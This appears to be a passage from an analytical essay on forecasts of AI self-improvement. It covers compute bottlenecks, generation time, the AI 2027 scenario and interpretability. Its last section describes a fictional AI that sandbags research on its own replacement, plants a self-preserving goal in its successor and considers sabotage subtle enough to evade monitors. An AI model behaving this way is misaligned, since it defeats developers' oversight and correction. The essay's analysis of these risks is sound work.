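The height of the ceiling depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the formula above. With an elasticity above 1 there is no ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an argument from Epoch AI that a shortage of computing power would end any acceleration driven by software. It considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited labour would make progress about 30 times as fast. Most of that gain would take a huge workforce. If the two inputs have equal weight, 100 times as much labour makes progress six times as fast, which would still be a very fast acceleration, and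 a million times as much makes it 24 times as fast.

A critic replying to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* on the Alignment Forum objects that the ceiling depends on an arbitrary starting point. If the only AI researcher in the world were a slow thinker called Bob, someone could use the same kind of formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as he does. Real laboratories are already far faster than that. The formula is also symmetrical, so it sets the same kind of limit on what extra computers could achieve with a fixed staff. These points are a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 30, though they don't show that there is no ceiling.

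Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from companies' behaviour, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity is above 1 if a 1% fall in this relative price leads companies to use more than 1% more computing power per employee. The first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace computing power quite easily.

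In a second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research depends on experiments nearly as large as the leading models, so experiments became more expensive as the models grew. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. With any elasticity below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. They consider this fairly implausible because people alone could then cause an explosion without any increase in effort.

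The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Opacity might matter most here, because understanding a network could reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-sized result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-sized test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. An advantage that kept growing, because each generation of AIs was better at predicting from small tests, might change them. Researchers who knew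 why a method worked in a small network could better judge whether it would work in a large one. But they don't always need to read weights to do this, as DeepMind's work on balancing model size and the amount of training text showed.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back even a large workforce of AI researchers. A commenter who worked at OpenAI replied that fast labour could partly make up for the shortage. The commenter guessed that if colleagues had AIs exactly as good as themselves but 100 times as fast, their projects would go about ten times as fast. In Cotra's calculation, too, a hundredfold increase in research labour makes progress ten times as fast.

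### Why generation time matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to design, train and test a successor before that successor can help build the next one. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that when improvement comes in such rounds, ability can become infinite by a definite date, as in the eight-year example, only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then. If every round takes at least a month, only a finite number fit, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite.

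Growth towards a vertical asymptote therefore requires generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Generations lasting 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on take two years in total. Generations lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Ability must grow without limit too, but the gain need not increase from one generation to the next.

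Even with a minimum generation time, growth can be far faster than exponential. Suppose that every round takes three months and adds the square of the AI's current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the first year, though it never reaches a vertical asymptote. If each round instead multiplies ability by the same factor, growth is exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Ord finds that case plausible, and describes progress that accelerates while AIs are shortening the loop, continues for a while at a fast but steady rate, and finally levels off. Even a constant tenfold speedup would bring ten years of progress every year.

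If an AI can't usefully edit its weights, each new generation needs more training, which can take months if it starts from scratch. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a March 2025 research note from Forethought, tentatively concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration somewhat but not stop it. Better software can also shorten training. If training becomes 16 times as efficient, a laboratory can cut a three-month run to about three weeks and use the remaining factor of four to make a better model. Simulations in the note produced longer delays than the theory did, because the theory assumes that training runs are already short when AIs take over the research.

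If self-editing worked, it could cut the time between generations of weights from months to hours or minutes. But Ord's result also requires ability to keep growing, and self-editing has shown no sign of that. The edits that Fan and colleagues studied left accuracy on finished answers at about 86%. A model that finished every answer with that accuracy would score about 86%, and this kind of edit could not raise its score further.

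*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives an example of a self-improvement loop with shrinking gains. A model with an IQ of 180 designs one with an IQ of 190, which designs one with an IQ of 195, and the series never gets past 200. Shorter rounds would only bring the series to its end sooner. Ord expects other short loops to run out too. An agent can redesign the programs around it in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, the gains will probably end quickly.

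Self-editing would therefore change forecasts a great deal if edits could add abilities a network lacked, or if each edit made the next easier to find. Ling and colleagues looked for the second effect and didn't find it, though they tested only a very small model.

### Self-understanding in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a well-known forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, does include an AI that rewrites its own weights. The forecast follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-3, which codes better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding.

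By June the speedup is tenfold. Computing power is still growing at its usual rate, so overall progress is only about five times as fast as it would be without AI. OpenBrain also stops launching giant training runs and instead keeps training its existing model almost continuously, which avoids much of the delay from retraining. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at 50 times human thinking speed and make algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast. They are better researchers than any human but don't have enough computing power for their experiments.

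None of these AIs understands its own weights. In *AI 2027*, explaining a network piece by piece is too hard even for Agent-3. The breakthrough comes in November, in the version of the story where OpenBrain decides not to slow down. Agent-4 first works out how tiny networks function and replaces them with more efficient programs. It then finds which of its methods work on larger networks and applies them to itself. The result is Agent-5, part neural network and part program, with many of its weights rewritten as "readable (albeit very long and arcane) code".

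Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons why this would make an AI more capable. Gradient descent takes small steps, so it can get stuck where only a large change would help. Networks also tend to learn many specialised tricks instead of one general method, which is why language models are so much worse than calculators at arithmetic.

AI 2027's explanation of why Agent-4 chooses this kind of research is more relevant to speed. Understanding networks takes a lot of thought but comparatively little computing power, so it suits a company with a vast AI workforce and too few chips. If this is right, readable weights would partly relieve the shortage of computing power that limits everything else OpenBrain's AIs do, and opacity would matter more as labour became more abundant.

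There is little evidence for such a breakthrough so far. Researchers have taken apart networks that do arithmetic, but a short exact program for research ability may not exist. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that they are guessing at this point in their forecast, and compare it to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Their forecast of rapid progress doesn't depend on such a breakthrough. They estimate how long people alone would need to reach each milestone and then adjust for how much AI would speed them up, without considering whether anyone can read weights. The fiftyfold speedup also comes before Agent-4 understands itself.

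In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Friction that has nothing to do with weights

A forecaster can also expect slow self-improvement without mentioning opacity. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models have become central to building their successors. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because friction will use up much of the gain.

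Some of this friction arises because AIs can automate only narrow research. An agent can lower a single measure of error, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. Researchers had similar hopes a few years ago for AutoML, which tried to automate network design, but Lambert says it never changed their job despite the hype.

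Adding more agents also helps less and less. A researcher can make good use of three or four at once, but few could think of useful work for 300. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about tasks that can only partly be divided among workers. If one-tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, unlimited workers can make it at most ten times as fast. The World Commerce Review column offers a partial reply, that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset such bottlenecks. In the example, if AIs learned to divide half of the sequential tenth among themselves, the project could go up to twenty times as fast.

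The last source of friction is organisational. Companies have to choose which projects get computing power, and Lambert doubts they will let AIs use billions of dollars' worth of it entirely on their own.

Unreadable weights don't come up in any of these arguments, though opacity may contribute to two of Lambert's observations. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without harming other abilities. Researchers could probably avoid more of that harm if they knew what each change would do. Lambert also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In the growth model, that would be a high value of *b*.

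The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is some evidence against steady linear progress. But Lambert had expected a big step in 2026, and one doubling of the pace doesn't show that it will double again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to several researchers who think AI is picking only the low-hanging fruit. It compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can't reach the higher branches, it will speed up the harvest for a while and then have little left to do.

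### Which forecasts need readable weights

People who disagree about self-improvement sometimes mean different things by it. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop better AIs, from a "hard" version, in which an AI redesigns itself into a more efficient system that keeps the same memories and goals. The hard version would seem to require the AI to understand a good deal about its own weights, whereas the easy version requires only good research.

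Most current forecasts concern the easy version. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a set of simple growth models by nine economists, two of them from METR. The most uncertain quantity in the models is how much a more capable AI would speed up algorithmic progress. METR lists several reasons why an acceleration might fade, such as shortages of data, computing power or experiments, or AIs whose skills are too specific. The list doesn't include unreadable weights. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of the listed reasons overwhelming, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

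In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which developers achieved without being able to read the models' weights.

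The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. But according to Whitfill and Wu, Erdil and colleagues had earlier found it possible, on mixed evidence, that the returns to research are high enough for an explosion.

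Either forecast could be right without anyone learning to read weights. Among the forecasts discussed here, only the seed-AI argument and the last step of the *AI 2027* story depend on an AI that understands how it works. If such understanding is likely to come soon, that is a reason to expect faster progress than the growth models predict, particularly if computing power is scarce.

### A successor that nobody can check

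Opacity could also stop self-improvement if an AI refused to build a successor whose goals it couldn't check. The risk of losing the original goals grows with each generation. If each successor has a 95% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the chance that the original goals survive 20 generations is about 36%.

*AI 2027* includes this problem in its plot. Agent-4 starts out knowing as little as its developers about how AI goals work, and it deliberately does poor work on research that would lead to its replacement. It eventually gives Agent-5 one overriding goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. So opacity slows Agent-4 only until it has the tools to understand itself.

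One reply is that an AI may not care what replaces it. For example, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, and only the collective tries to preserve itself. An AI trained to make research progress might also value a better successor as an achievement, whatever the successor went on to do.

A reluctant AI may also be unable to stop the process. As long as people control training, they can build the successor themselves or give the work to another model. In the story, Agent-4 keeps doing most of its assigned work because OpenBrain would notice if it stopped being useful and would train the refusal away. Sabotage would be more effective than open refusal, but only if it were subtle enough for monitors to miss.

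Competition weakens the argument further. People already build AIs whose goals they can't fully check, partly because they fear rivals will do it first. An AI that expected its developers to replace it anyway could reason the same way and prefer a successor that probably shared its goals over one that somebody else designed.

If an AI could read weights well enough to learn a successor's goals, it would have less reason to hold back from building that successor. Interpretability could then speed up self-improvement even if it revealed no useful edits. Developers could also use it to check the successor before letting the AI continue, if they could understand the results or trust whoever explained them.
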